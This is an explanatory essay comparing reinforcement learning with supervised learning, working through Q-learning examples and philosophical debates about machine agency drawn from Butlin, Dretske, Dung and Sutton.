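# Do reinforcement learning agents differ in kind from supervised models?

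## Learning from examples and learning from consequences

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that improve from data. Most of today's systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. Researchers classify these procedures mainly by the feedback they use. In supervised learning, each input comes with its correct output, and the network learns to reproduce the pairing. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system takes actions that change its surroundings and receives a numerical score for the results, and training adjusts the system to increase its total score.

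Researchers call a reinforcement learning (RL) system an "agent", but they rarely use the word for a spam filter or a program that labels photographs. This may be only a habit, but some philosophers and computer scientists take the word literally and hold that RL systems act, while supervised systems only produce outputs. Some add that we have more reason to credit a system with understanding what it deals with if it has acted and observed the results. Others think the difference is one of degree, training data, or vocabulary. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different parts of the two definitions in mind.

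### Two objectives

The textbook form of supervised learning appears in a 2004 chapter by Barto and Dietterich, *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*. The learner gets a set of examples, each an input $x$ with an output $y$. The inputs come from some fixed probability distribution $D(x)$, and an unknown function assigns the outputs, perhaps with a little noise, as when a human judge makes occasional errors. In character recognition, $x$ would be the pixels of a scanned letter and $y$ the letter. The learner produces a hypothesis $h$, its best guess at the unknown function, and a loss function $L$ measures how far $h(x)$ is from $y$. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The goal is the hypothesis with the smallest expected loss:

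$$\sum_x D(x)\,L\big(y,h(x)\big)$$

This quantity is the sum of the errors on all possible inputs, each weighted by how often that input occurs. Nobody can compute it directly because $D$ is unknown, so training reduces the average error on the available examples.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022), a philosophical paper about which machine learning systems are agents, uses the 2012 image classifier AlexNet as its standard example of supervised learning. During training, the network receives an image and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. An algorithm then uses the correct label to calculate how to change each weight so that the right category would have scored higher. The examples are independent of one another, so mistaking one picture for a cat does not make a panda more likely to come next. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) calls such tasks passive.

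RL addresses a different problem, in which nobody can supply the right answers but attempts can still be scored. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a phone user looking for reception in an unfamiliar place, who walks around watching the signal indicator. Each reading shows how good the signal is at the current spot, but not where the best spot is. The user has to explore and remember the results.

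Researchers model tasks with many steps as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states $s$ and a set of actions $a$. A transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the score for that step. *Reinforcement learning*, in the MIT Open Learning Library's course notes, describes the interaction as a repeating sequence in which the learner observes an input, generates an output, observes a reward and then observes the next input. This is a perception-decision-action loop, in which a system observes, chooses, changes its surroundings by its choice and observes again.

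Two more terms complete the picture. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does, however the system came by it. The return is the total reward collected from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counted for less. RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define this objective as an average over all the ways a run might go, which amounts to a weighted sum:

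$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\tau} p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau),\qquad G(\tau)=r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and $p_\pi(\tau)$ is its probability under policy $\pi$. The return of the run is $G(\tau)$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward forty steps away counts about two thirds as much as an immediate one.

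Both formulas are weighted averages of scores. The supervised weights $D(x)$ are the same whatever hypothesis the learner tries, whereas the RL weights $p_\pi(\tau)$ depend on the policy, because the policy helps determine which states the system encounters and therefore what data it learns from.

### Feedback on one move

In a chess position where White can capture a pawn with the queen or castle, a partly trained network might give 60 per cent of its probability to the capture and 10 per cent to castling.

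Under supervised training, the position comes from a collection of games by strong players, and the master playing White castled. Training treats castling as the right move and raises its probability in this position and similar ones. The network is corrected towards castling immediately, whichever move it favoured. The correction is only as good as the master's choice, and the master may have missed something.

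Under RL, the network plays the capture in an actual game and receives a reward of 0. It also receives 0 for the moves that follow, because the usual scheme for chess, as Barto and Dietterich describe it, gives a nonzero reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with 0 for a draw. If White is checkmated forty moves later, the network receives −1, but it can't tell from that number whether the pawn capture was the mistake or whether it was a later move, such as the thirty-first. It also can't tell whether castling would have been better. To find that out, it has to castle in another game and see what happens.

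RL algorithms therefore need a way to spread a late result over earlier choices. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the return to expect from each action in each state. After every move, it adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state, then shifts the old estimate towards that sum. Positions just before checkmate get bad estimates first. The next time a game reaches one of them, the algorithm also lowers its estimate for the move that led there, and over many games the lower estimates spread back towards the opening. Butlin stresses that, as a result, an action that earns nothing itself can come to have a high estimate because of what it makes possible later.

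Butlin draws from such cases two features that separate the settings. Supervised learning gives feedback that specifies the correct output for the input just given, which RL does not. In RL, unlike in supervised learning, the system's outputs also affect its later inputs. Barto and Dietterich rely on much the same two facts when they ask whether the difference is fundamental or would disappear under a suitable reformulation. They answer that anyone can turn a supervised task into an RL task by treating a small loss as a large reward, though there seems little reason to, since the new problem is harder. In general, an RL task can't be turned into a supervised one. They also warn that researchers do not fully agree on where to draw the lines, and that newer methods can blur some of them or make them irrelevant.

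### The settings in between

The warning was fair. Several widely used forms of training have one feature of RL without the other, as the table shows.

| Training setting | Does the feedback specify the correct output? | Do the learner's outputs change its later inputs during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on labelled images | Yes | No |
| Self-supervised pre-training | Yes, the next token of the text | No |
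| Imitation learning from records | Yes, the action the demonstrator took | No |
| Imitation learning with an expert correcting the learner's own runs | Yes | Yes |
| Bandit problems | No, a reward | No |
| Offline RL | No, recorded rewards | No |
| Online RL | No, a reward | Yes |
| Self-play | No, usually the result of the game | Yes, and training changes the opponent too |

Language models begin with self-supervised pre-training. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The text itself supplies the right answer, so no human has to label it. Otherwise, as Butlin notes, this is very similar to ordinary supervised learning, because the feedback specifies the right output and a wrong guess doesn't affect the text that comes next.

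Imitation learning is supervised learning of a policy from records of someone else's actions. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a person driving down a highway while a computer logs the car's position in the lane and the driver's steering. A network then learns to map position to steering. Training is as passive as learning to label photographs, but once the network drives, its outputs affect what it encounters next. A small steering error can put the car somewhere the careful human driver never went, perhaps with its right wheels off the asphalt, and the log has no examples of what to do there. Levine and colleagues discuss a remedy in which the partly trained network drives and an expert supplies the correct action for every state it reaches. The states are then on-policy data, meaning data produced by the system's own current behaviour. This procedure has the loop that people associate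 with RL, but the feedback is still the correct action, and there is no reward.

Bandit problems, named after slot machines, have the opposite mix. A system chooses repeatedly among several levers with different unknown payouts and must find the best one. It receives rewards but is never told which choice was correct. Pulling a lever does not change the situation it faces on the next pull, so it cannot use one pull to improve its position for later ones.

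Offline RL is the hardest form of RL to separate neatly from supervised learning. The learner receives a fixed set of records of some other policy's behaviour, each giving a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and never interacts with the environment during training. Levine and colleagues remark that this setup resembles standard supervised learning more closely than ordinary RL does, with the records serving as the training set. The objective is still $J(\pi)$, as before. For example, a network trained to imitate the doctors in a set of hospital records would learn to treat patients as they did. An offline RL system would also use the patients' outcomes to look for a policy that does better than the doctors did. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that researchers often judge offline methods by this comparison, using an imitator of the recorded behaviour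 as the baseline.

Offline RL tries to do better than the behavior recorded in its data, so it has to estimate the results of actions that nobody took. Levine and colleagues consider this the method's central difficulty. Supervised learning normally has to do well on new data of the same kind as its training data, while offline RL sets out to behave differently from its data and so has to judge situations the data may not cover. The field still classifies the method as RL, even though it learns without interaction, and Bista's recent textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the major families of deep RL. The method still learns from consequences, because the records include the results of actions someone else took.

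Self-play, a form of RL in which the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the learner, is the furthest from learning from examples. The system's moves change the positions it will face, and its learning also changes its opponent, so a tactic that once won may later fail. Self-play requires no human games. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the early 1990s, and Barto and Dietterich report that human experts changed how they play certain positions after studying its policy. Training a system only to imitate those experts would not have pushed it toward the better moves.

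Many systems are also trained in more than one of these settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of one of the leading language models of 2026, credits the model to work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning, a combination that is now normal for frontier models. Such a model cannot simply be classified as "an RL system" or "a supervised system".

### Where a difference in kind could lie

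Two things differ in kind, not merely in degree, if one has a property the other lacks entirely. There are at least four places to look for such a property when comparing RL with supervised learning.

The difference could lie in the learning signal, which is a reward in RL and a correct answer in supervised learning. It could also lie in whether the system generated its own training data or received someone else's. Both of these concern how the system was trained. A third possibility is that the finished networks compute different things. Perhaps RL tends to produce internal machinery, such as a model of what will follow from each action, that supervised training does not. A fourth is how the system is connected to its surroundings in use. A steering network trained to copy a human driver is in a perception-decision-action loop on the road, although it was not in one during training. A pre-trained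 language model is also in a loop, in a sense, when it writes, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

These four don't always occur together, though people often talk as though they do, and one example is enough to show this. DQN, a program from 2015, learned to play Atari video games by RL. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, its outputs were joystick actions and its reward came from the score. Suppose engineers train a system like this until it plays well and then permanently freeze its weights, as is common. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes the field's habit of treating learning as the search for a solution, after which learning can stop, and argues for treating it as continual adaptation.

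The frozen network was trained by reinforcement learning, using rewards and data generated by its own actions. It no longer receives rewards or learns. It is now a fixed function from screens to joystick actions, the same type of object as a trained image classifier.

Suppose the frozen network plays a few million games, and a fresh network is trained by supervised learning on records of every screen and action until it copies the original perfectly. The two networks then choose the same action on every screen, and both can play the game. They have the same outputs and the same connection to the game, but differ in their training signal and the source of their data. They may also differ internally, since different computations can produce the same outputs. For Butlin, training history determines agency, so the frozen original is an agent and its copy is not. Someone who looks only at what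 the networks do has no grounds for distinguishing them.

If we disconnect the frozen network from the console and show it old screenshots in random order, recording which action it prefers for each, its outputs no longer affect its inputs. Its weights haven't changed, but it now works as a classifier, sorting pictures into "left", "right" and "fire". It is still an agent if what counts is a history of learning from reward, but not if an agent has to be in a loop with its environment.

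The mathematics of RL does not settle which of these answers is right. Abel and colleagues point out that the field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. The agent appears in the formula for $J(\pi)$ only as $\pi$, a mapping from states to actions. The formula would apply equally well to a mapping that engineers copied from records or wrote by hand.

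Butlin holds that a system is an agent because it has a history of learning from consequences, which supervised training cannot provide. A related view is that a system that has tried things for itself, especially against an opponent that exploits its mistakes, understands its subject in a way that training on examples cannot match. Some researchers reply that the difference is one of degree, because both procedures adjust the same sort of network using updates whose equations look similar. Others locate the difference in the data, and expect supervised learning to produce the same abilities if the examples record enough actions and their results. The most deflationary position is that "agent" names a role in the training set-up, and that calling a system an agent therefore implies nothing about the trained network.

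## The argument that learning from consequences makes an agent

Wong (2025) notes that philosophers writing about artificial agents often give ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents, but do not examine whether or how a machine could be one. Butlin addresses this question and makes the most developed case for taking RL researchers' use of the word "agent" literally.

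His subject is minimal agency, the least a system needs to count as acting rather than merely producing outputs. People make plans, cooperate, have emotions and reflect on their motives, but he considers none of these essential. He sets aside theories designed mainly for living things and starts from the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, whose theory is abstract enough to apply to a neural network.

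### A bird, a plant and an image classifier

Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. In Butlin's summary, an output of type B is an action if it comes about in the following way:

1. Some type of internal state, R, goes along with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in state R.
3. Part of the reason it learns this is that R goes along with E.

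A bird can learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at one and finds it tasty, and with repetition a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If it had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would not have been rewarded. Dretske held that the state thereby comes to represent red pellets. He was even willing to say that the bird thinks there is a red pellet in front of it, and that it pecks because of what this thought is about.

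However, by Dretske's conditions, the image classifier AlexNet also acts when it labels a photograph. After some training, a certain pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas. This pattern causes the network to give "panda" a high probability, and training preserved the connection because of that correlation. Butlin thinks AlexNet does not act, because it performs a function but pursues no goal. A heart also performs a function, and we don't call it an agent. Butlin's objection rests on an intuition, and a reader willing to call AlexNet a very simple agent can reject it.

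The learning requirement is also open to challenge. Daniel Dennett asked why evolution or design could not set up the connection just as well. Butlin replies that without the requirement, we would have to count thermostats as agents, along with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Both have internal states that correlate with something outside them and cause a suitable output. He adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, and otherwise accepts Dretske's point.

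Räz (2016) gives a fuller defence in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. He argues that an agent has to control what it does, so the mechanism behind its behaviour has to be its own, and that it comes to own the mechanism by learning. On this view, a newborn baby is not yet an agent. A machine's designers gradually give up control as the machine acquires it. Räz's example is a small program that defends a line against an attacker, who shows a left or right arrow before each move. The program starts without information about what the arrows mean and learns from rewards which way to move.

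This supports the claim that agents must learn, but it doesn't help Butlin exclude AlexNet, which also learns. If the attacker's next arrow doesn't depend on whether the program blocked the last attack, looking beyond the present move can't improve the program's results, so its situation is closer to AlexNet's than to a chess player's.

In 1993 Dretske concluded from the learning requirement that genuine intelligence can't be artificial, because a machine hasn't learned what its engineers build into it. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published with his article, distinguishes between a system's acquiring an internal state and that state's coming to represent something. Engineers could build in states that will predictably become representations once the machine is in use. If so, a machine might need much less learning history than Dretske supposed.

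### Sensitivity to instrumental value

Butlin keeps the learning requirement and adds a condition on what kind of learning it must be. The added condition concerns instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. On his "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives some of its outputs in response to particular inputs, and learning is part of the process that led it to do so.
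2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about which inputs follow from which outputs influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

An episode is a complete run, such as one game. AlexNet fails the second condition because its outputs do not affect its next input. Even if they did, training that only compares each output with its correct label could not use that effect.

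Q-learning, the method behind the Atari player DQN, shows what it means to pass. After each action the algorithm calculates an error, which Butlin gives as

$$\delta = R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the old estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the reward, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new state. The algorithm multiplies this error by the learning rate, $\alpha$, and adds the result to the old estimate.

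Suppose a system in state $s_1$ has two options. Action $a_3$ gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Action $a_2$ gives no reward but leads to $s_2$, where action $a_4$ gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The system tries each route twice.

| Step | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First try of $a_3$ in $s_1$ | $2-0=2$ | $Q(s_1,a_3)=1$ |
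| Second try of $a_3$ in $s_1$ | $2-1=1$ | $Q(s_1,a_3)=1.5$ |
| First try of $a_2$ in $s_1$ | $0+0.9\times0-0=0$ | $Q(s_1,a_2)=0$ |
| then $a_4$ in $s_2$ | $10-0=10$ | $Q(s_2,a_4)=5$ |
| Second try of $a_2$ in $s_1$ | $0+0.9\times5-0=4.5$ | $Q(s_1,a_2)=2.25$ |
| then $a_4$ in $s_2$ | $10-5=5$ | $Q(s_2,a_4)=7.5$ |

After one try of each route, $a_3$ has the higher estimate, 1 to 0. After two tries, $a_2$ is ahead by 2.25 to 1.5, although it has never earned any reward itself. Its estimate rose because it leads to a state from which the system can get a reward of 10. With further tries, the estimates for $a_2$ and $a_3$ approach 9 and 2.

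A supervised learner given the label $a_2$ for $s_1$ would learn the same preference faster, but the calculation would not include $s_2$ or the reward of 10. Whoever wrote the label may have known why $a_2$ was right, but training would not use that knowledge.

The example also shows that reward alone is not enough. If we set $\gamma$ to 0, the estimate for $a_2$ stays at 0 however often the system tries that action, and the system settles on $a_3$. It still learns from reward, but only from immediate reward.

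If the four runs were records of someone else's choices, as in offline RL, the same updates would give the same 2.25 and 1.5. Read literally, the definition makes a system that learned offline in this way an agent. Yet in denying that pre-trained language models are agents, Butlin writes that a system can learn to produce one output for the sake of later ones only if its own outputs affected its inputs in training. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where credit passes from $a_4$ back to $a_2$ whether the system took the actions itself or was trained on records of them. The definition seems the better guide to his view.

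### Which systems pass

Butlin tests the definition on several other methods, and the small environment above is enough to show how each one works.

In Monte Carlo control, the system follows a fixed policy through many complete episodes and records the total reward that followed each action in each state. It averages these totals, shifts its policy towards the actions with higher averages, and repeats. In our example the average is 10 after $a_2$ and 2 after $a_3$. The system never represents that $a_2$ leads to $s_2$, but the total is 10 because $a_2$ leads there, so information about consequences has influenced the learning. Butlin counts such systems as agents, so his condition evidently does not require a system to represent how its actions lead to reward.

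Model-based RL is the opposite case. One such algorithm, R-Max, keeps one table of the state to expect after each action and another of the reward to expect in each state. It fills in both from experience, then calculates the total reward for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action of the best sequence. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares 10 with 2 and chooses $a_2$, but it would choose $a_3$ if it looked only one step ahead. Butlin counts R-Max as an agent because it uses what it has learned to look more than one step ahead.

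Systems that solve bandit problems generally fail Butlin's test for agency, however much reward they collect, because pulling a lever can't make a later pull more rewarding. Systems that plan with a model supplied by a programmer also fail, because they have learned nothing. If an engineer types the correct tables into R-Max, the program still looks two steps ahead and chooses $a_2$, but Butlin considers this instrumental behaviour without agency. He says the same of a robot programmed to move efficiently through a particular maze. Yet an R-Max system that has correctly filled in its own tables does the same calculation on the same numbers, and differs only in how it got them.

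Frozen policies raise the question of when a system has to be learning to count as an agent. One view is that an agent is anything with the capacity to learn in the right way. On that view, an untrained network is already an agent, and it stops being one when engineers freeze its weights. Butlin sees some attraction in this but prefers to start from actions, which he takes to be outputs with the right kind of cause. On his account, an untrained network that moves at random is not acting. It gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after freezing because that learning still explains its outputs.

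He also considers the idea that an action needs reasoning at the moment of choice. He rejects it because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning between input and output, so the idea can't distinguish them. He thinks they differ in why each came to give the outputs it gives.

### Functions and goals

For Butlin, this distinction matters because agents have goals and can fail to achieve them. A glacier changes its surroundings, but it can't do so well or badly, since there is nothing it is supposed to achieve. Butlin wants to explain where the standard of failure comes from without appealing to anyone's interpretation.

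Butlin borrows the explanation from the philosophy of biology. On a widely held theory, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood caused them to persist through natural selection, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. The theory needs limits, because not everything that persists through its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection. Training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects, much as selection preserves hearts that pump.

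On this account, many parts of AlexNet have functions. The pattern that responds to pandas has the function of raising the probability of "panda", and it malfunctions if it responds to a football. But these functions belong to parts of the network, as pumping belongs to the heart, whereas a goal belongs to a whole system. In RL, the feedback includes the next input as well as the reward, and the algorithm uses the relation between them to make greater reward over an episode more likely. We can then explain the choice of $a_2$ by its contribution to the total reward across the episode, which only the whole system can play through. This is what Butlin means by a goal, and he holds that all agents, and only agents, have goals in this sense.

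He warns that this is not what we mean when we say that a person has a goal in mind. He also leaves testing the account against biology for later work. Implying that most animals are agents and most plants are not would count in the account's favour. A creature that carries out a long sequence of useful behaviour entirely by instinct would be a difficult case, because the definition requires learning.

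The system's goals also come from outside it. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, imagines an RL agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. It may end up with grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it can't knowingly and competently choose them over cheese. It also can't learn to reverse this preference, because the reward function is the standard for what counts as an improvement in its learning. If engineers let it learn its reward function too, they have to supply a higher standard for that learning, and that standard is then fixed.

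Sripada concludes that such agents are not truly morally responsible for what they do, and Butlin does not claim that they are. But Sripada's point limits how much independence an agent can gain from learning, since designers decide that cheese is what matters and the agent learns only how to get it. Designers also choose the loss function in supervised learning, so this limit is no reason to consider either kind of system a better candidate for agency.

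### The copy that behaves the same

The best-known objection is that a supervised model could copy a trained RL system's behavior exactly. If the original is an agent, it seems arbitrary to deny that the copy is one too.

Butlin denies it anyway. He admits that in a sense the mimic's outputs also have an instrumental explanation. It chooses $a_2$ because the records showed $a_2$, and they showed $a_2$ because $a_2$ leads to the larger reward. But the mimic's training was not sensitive to that fact, since it would have learned $a_3$ just as readily if the records had shown $a_3$. Describing the mimic as choosing $a_2$ for the sake of the 10 is therefore, he says, an interpretation of the function it was trained to copy. The original's learning algorithm is itself sensitive to the later reward.

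Butlin's theory makes agency depend on history, and philosophers have a standard thought experiment for testing such theories. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact physical replica of him, known as Swampman. Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Many people find it obvious that Swampman has beliefs, yet if beliefs require a history of selection or learning, he has none. Butlin's theory likewise implies that Swampman is not an agent at first, and Butlin accepts this as correct.

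The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out several replies from defenders of historical theories. Some try to weaken the intuition that Swampman has beliefs. They argue that we assume he has a history, even though he has none in the story, because nothing so intricately organised arises in nature without selection or design. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander compare the case to water. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H2O, although no such thing was possible. In the same way, a Swampman with beliefs may be imaginable but impossible. David Papineau argues instead that the theory concerns the actual world, so a merely imaginary creature can't refute it.

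Papineau's reply won't help with the mimic, because the mimic is not imaginary. Engineers routinely train networks to copy other networks. The mimic also resembles the original because it was trained on the original's records, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson and that their likeness is a pure accident. So someone could accept Butlin's verdict on Swampman and still think that the mimic has the right kind of history, though indirectly.

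This is harder to dismiss if an engineer copies a frozen agent's weights to a second computer. The network there has never interacted with anything, and Butlin says that his claims concern particular running systems, not algorithms. Yet it would be very odd if the original were an agent and the copy were not. He could reply that histories can be inherited. My heart has its function because of what my ancestors' hearts did, and the copied network has its structure because of what the original learned. That seems right, but then he needs a reason why copying the weights passes the history on and copying the behaviour doesn't. The natural reason is that the file preserves the structure that reward shaped, while the mimic's training builds a new structure to match the outputs. That difference is real, but it is a subtle basis for distinguishing agents from everything else.

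Training history at least affects how we should judge the two systems. Suppose the original makes a bad move in some rare position and loses. It has failed by the standard its training gave it. If the mimic makes the same move, it has done what its training selected it to do, which was to match the record. Butlin's distinction helps explain why the networks have their dispositions and what counts as an error in them, but it doesn't help predict the next move of a perfect copy.

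Butlin's later definitions of agency put less weight on an agent's past. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise a 2024 paper in which he defines an agent as something that can produce outputs that may be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report he wrote with several others, describes minimal agency as the ability to learn from feedback and select outputs in pursuit of goals. Read strictly, that description excludes frozen policies, which can no longer learn, although his 2022 paper counted them as agents.

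Other accounts don't consider a system's history. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently as the essential property of agency. That would change Butlin's verdicts considerably. A planner whose model an engineer wrote appears to qualify, while DQN becomes doubtful because it learns values for actions without an explicit model of their results. We would have to examine the mimic's internal workings to know whether it qualifies.

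### Acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) distinguishes a more demanding form of agency among the systems he counts as agents. Some model-based RL systems search forward through a model of the environment to work out where their actions would lead before choosing one. He argues that we may reasonably describe these systems as acting for reasons.

After four runs in the small environment, the Q-learning system's table assigns $a_2$ a value of 2.25 but does not record why this is higher than 1.5. A system with a learned model, by contrast, represents that $a_2$ leads to $s_2$ and that a reward of 10 is available from there. These facts count in favour of $a_2$ given the system's goal, and the system uses them to choose $a_2$, so in ordinary language they are its reasons.

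Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks this description is too generous. Butlin has identified what psychologists call goal-directed control, which means choosing actions based on both what they lead to and how valuable those outcomes are. Psychologists contrast it with habit, in which the learned values attach to the actions themselves. Acting for a reason, as most philosophers understand it, requires that the reason belong to the agent. The human brain makes many calculations about possible outcomes when controlling movement, and we can neither reflect on them nor experience them. If using information about outcomes were enough for acting for a reason, these calculations would count as intentional actions too.

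Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. The beliefs must have some internal structure, change with new evidence, and be separate enough from motivation to combine with different goals. He allows that some current or near-future model-based systems might have beliefs of this kind. Reflecting on one's reasons is a much more demanding condition, and he leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without meeting it.

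Butlin himself now separates goals from richer states such as desires. According to the slides on *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, his 2024 paper discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds but sees nothing good about doing so. The state that moves him combines with his beliefs to produce action, yet it doesn't seem to be a proper desire. Butlin takes the case to show that we should call a state a desire only if it has a richer role than producing action that promotes a goal.

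More broadly, Dung disagrees with the search for a single dividing line. He describes agency along five dimensions and says it doesn't always make sense to ask which of two systems has more of it. The table below applies his dimensions to a frozen game-playing network trained by RL, such as DQN, and to its supervised copy.

| Dimension | What it measures | RL-trained network | Supervised copy |
|---|---|---|---|
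| Goal-directedness | How much it helps to explain behaviour by goals; at the high end, choice based on the value of expected outcomes | Low | Low |
| Autonomy | Starting to behave without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Moderate | Moderate |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a human to carry out the action | Low, since its world is virtual | Low, for the same reason |
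| Planning | Making choices that depend on one another over time; the minimum is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Minimal | None, if the system must learn this sensitivity from consequences |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | None | None |

The networks differ only in planning, and only because Dung adopts Butlin's requirement that a system learn about instrumental relations instead of having them built in. Even there, one could argue that the copy has learned about them indirectly. Dung and Butlin disagree more clearly about chess engines. Dung gives a chess engine as a minimal example of goal-directedness, because we can often understand its play better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. Butlin would say that the engine is not an agent at all if programmers wrote its rules and its evaluation of positions by hand.

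## The argument from experience and from opponents

Someone could accept everything Butlin says about the word "agent" and still wonder whether the distinction matters in practice. Several people who built reinforcement learning think it matters a great deal, because they hold that learning from consequences gives a system something that learning from examples cannot. Sometimes they mean ability, and predict that such systems will do things no imitator ever will. At other times they mean understanding, and say that an imitator has only learned what people say about the world. They often make both claims in the same sentence, but either could be true without the other. For example, if understanding takes more than winning, a chess program might beat everyone alive without understanding anything.

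### What makes an answer wrong

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern RL, makes both claims. He defended them at length against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*.

Sutton's argument about understanding starts from the premise that a belief can only amount to knowledge if something could show it to be wrong. An RL agent has a goal, so its reward determines whether an action was good. It can also predict what an action will lead to and then check whether the prediction was right. Sutton says a language model answering a user has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong. It can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen.

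When a robot that learns by RL pulls at a stuck bicycle seat post, whether the post moves affects what the robot does next time. A language model asked how to free the post writes the sort of advice a mechanic would write. If the advice fails, the user may never mention it, and the model's weights stay the same even if the user does.

Patel objected that pre-training is full of surprises and corrections, and about the mechanics he is right. For each token $x_t$ in the training text, the loss is

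$$\ell=-\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. If it gave only 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and training pushes harder on the weights.

Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. That describes a model in use, which generates its own tokens, better than it describes a model in training. A transcript includes both speakers, so a model trained on it has to predict the replies as well as the remarks. A laboratory notebook records what the chemist did and then what happened, so the model can predict the result and be corrected by the next line. This is a kind of ground truth, but it is second-hand, because training fits the model to false records as strongly as to true ones. Sutton is still right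 that pre-training never tests the model's own actions.

Sutton also complains that language models stop learning once people start using them. Patel pointed out that a model can notice halfway through a maths problem that its approach is failing and switch to another. Sutton wasn't persuaded, because nothing in the network changes. Yet *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which he wrote with David Silver, the leader of DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, uses a broader standard. It counts adapting "in-context based on feedback from the environment" as a way of learning from experience, alongside changing the weights. And if frozen weights rule out intelligence, they also rule it out for an RL agent that plays Atari with frozen weights. The complaint separates systems that are still learning from systems that have stopped, not RL from supervised learning.

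Sutton's own design for an agent makes the distinction even harder to draw. The agent has a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a component that works out the current state, and a world model that predicts what each action will lead to. He told Patel that the agent does not learn the world model from reward. It acts, sees what happened and adjusts its predictions to fit. The observed outcome supplies the correct answer, just as text supplies the next token. So the part of the agent that can best be said to understand the world learns by something very close to self-supervised prediction. The difference is that the agent learns from its own experience and chooses the actions that produce it.

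His claim about ability doesn't depend on any of this. He argues that language models draw on a finite stock of human writing, and that systems able to generate new experience will eventually overtake them, as general methods have overtaken hand-built knowledge before. This forecast could come true even if today's language models understand a good deal.

### Squirrels and schools

People learn a great deal from being told things, which seems to count against Sutton's view. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting. The hunter has to find the seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, and no one could work out all the steps alone. Each generation copies its elders and perhaps makes small improvements.

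Sutton accepted the account but called such imitation a small addition to trial and error. He argued that squirrels learn about their world without going to school, and that nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that a teacher can tell a student that the capital of France is Paris, but can't supply the muscle movements for saying "Paris". Javed, his former student, added that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound.

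This seems right at the level of muscles, but the pupil still got the fact about France from someone else as a correct answer, and practising pronunciation added nothing to that fact. The squirrels show that an animal can become intelligent without instruction, but not that what we learn by instruction isn't knowledge. Most people, for example, know about Antarctica only from what others have told them.

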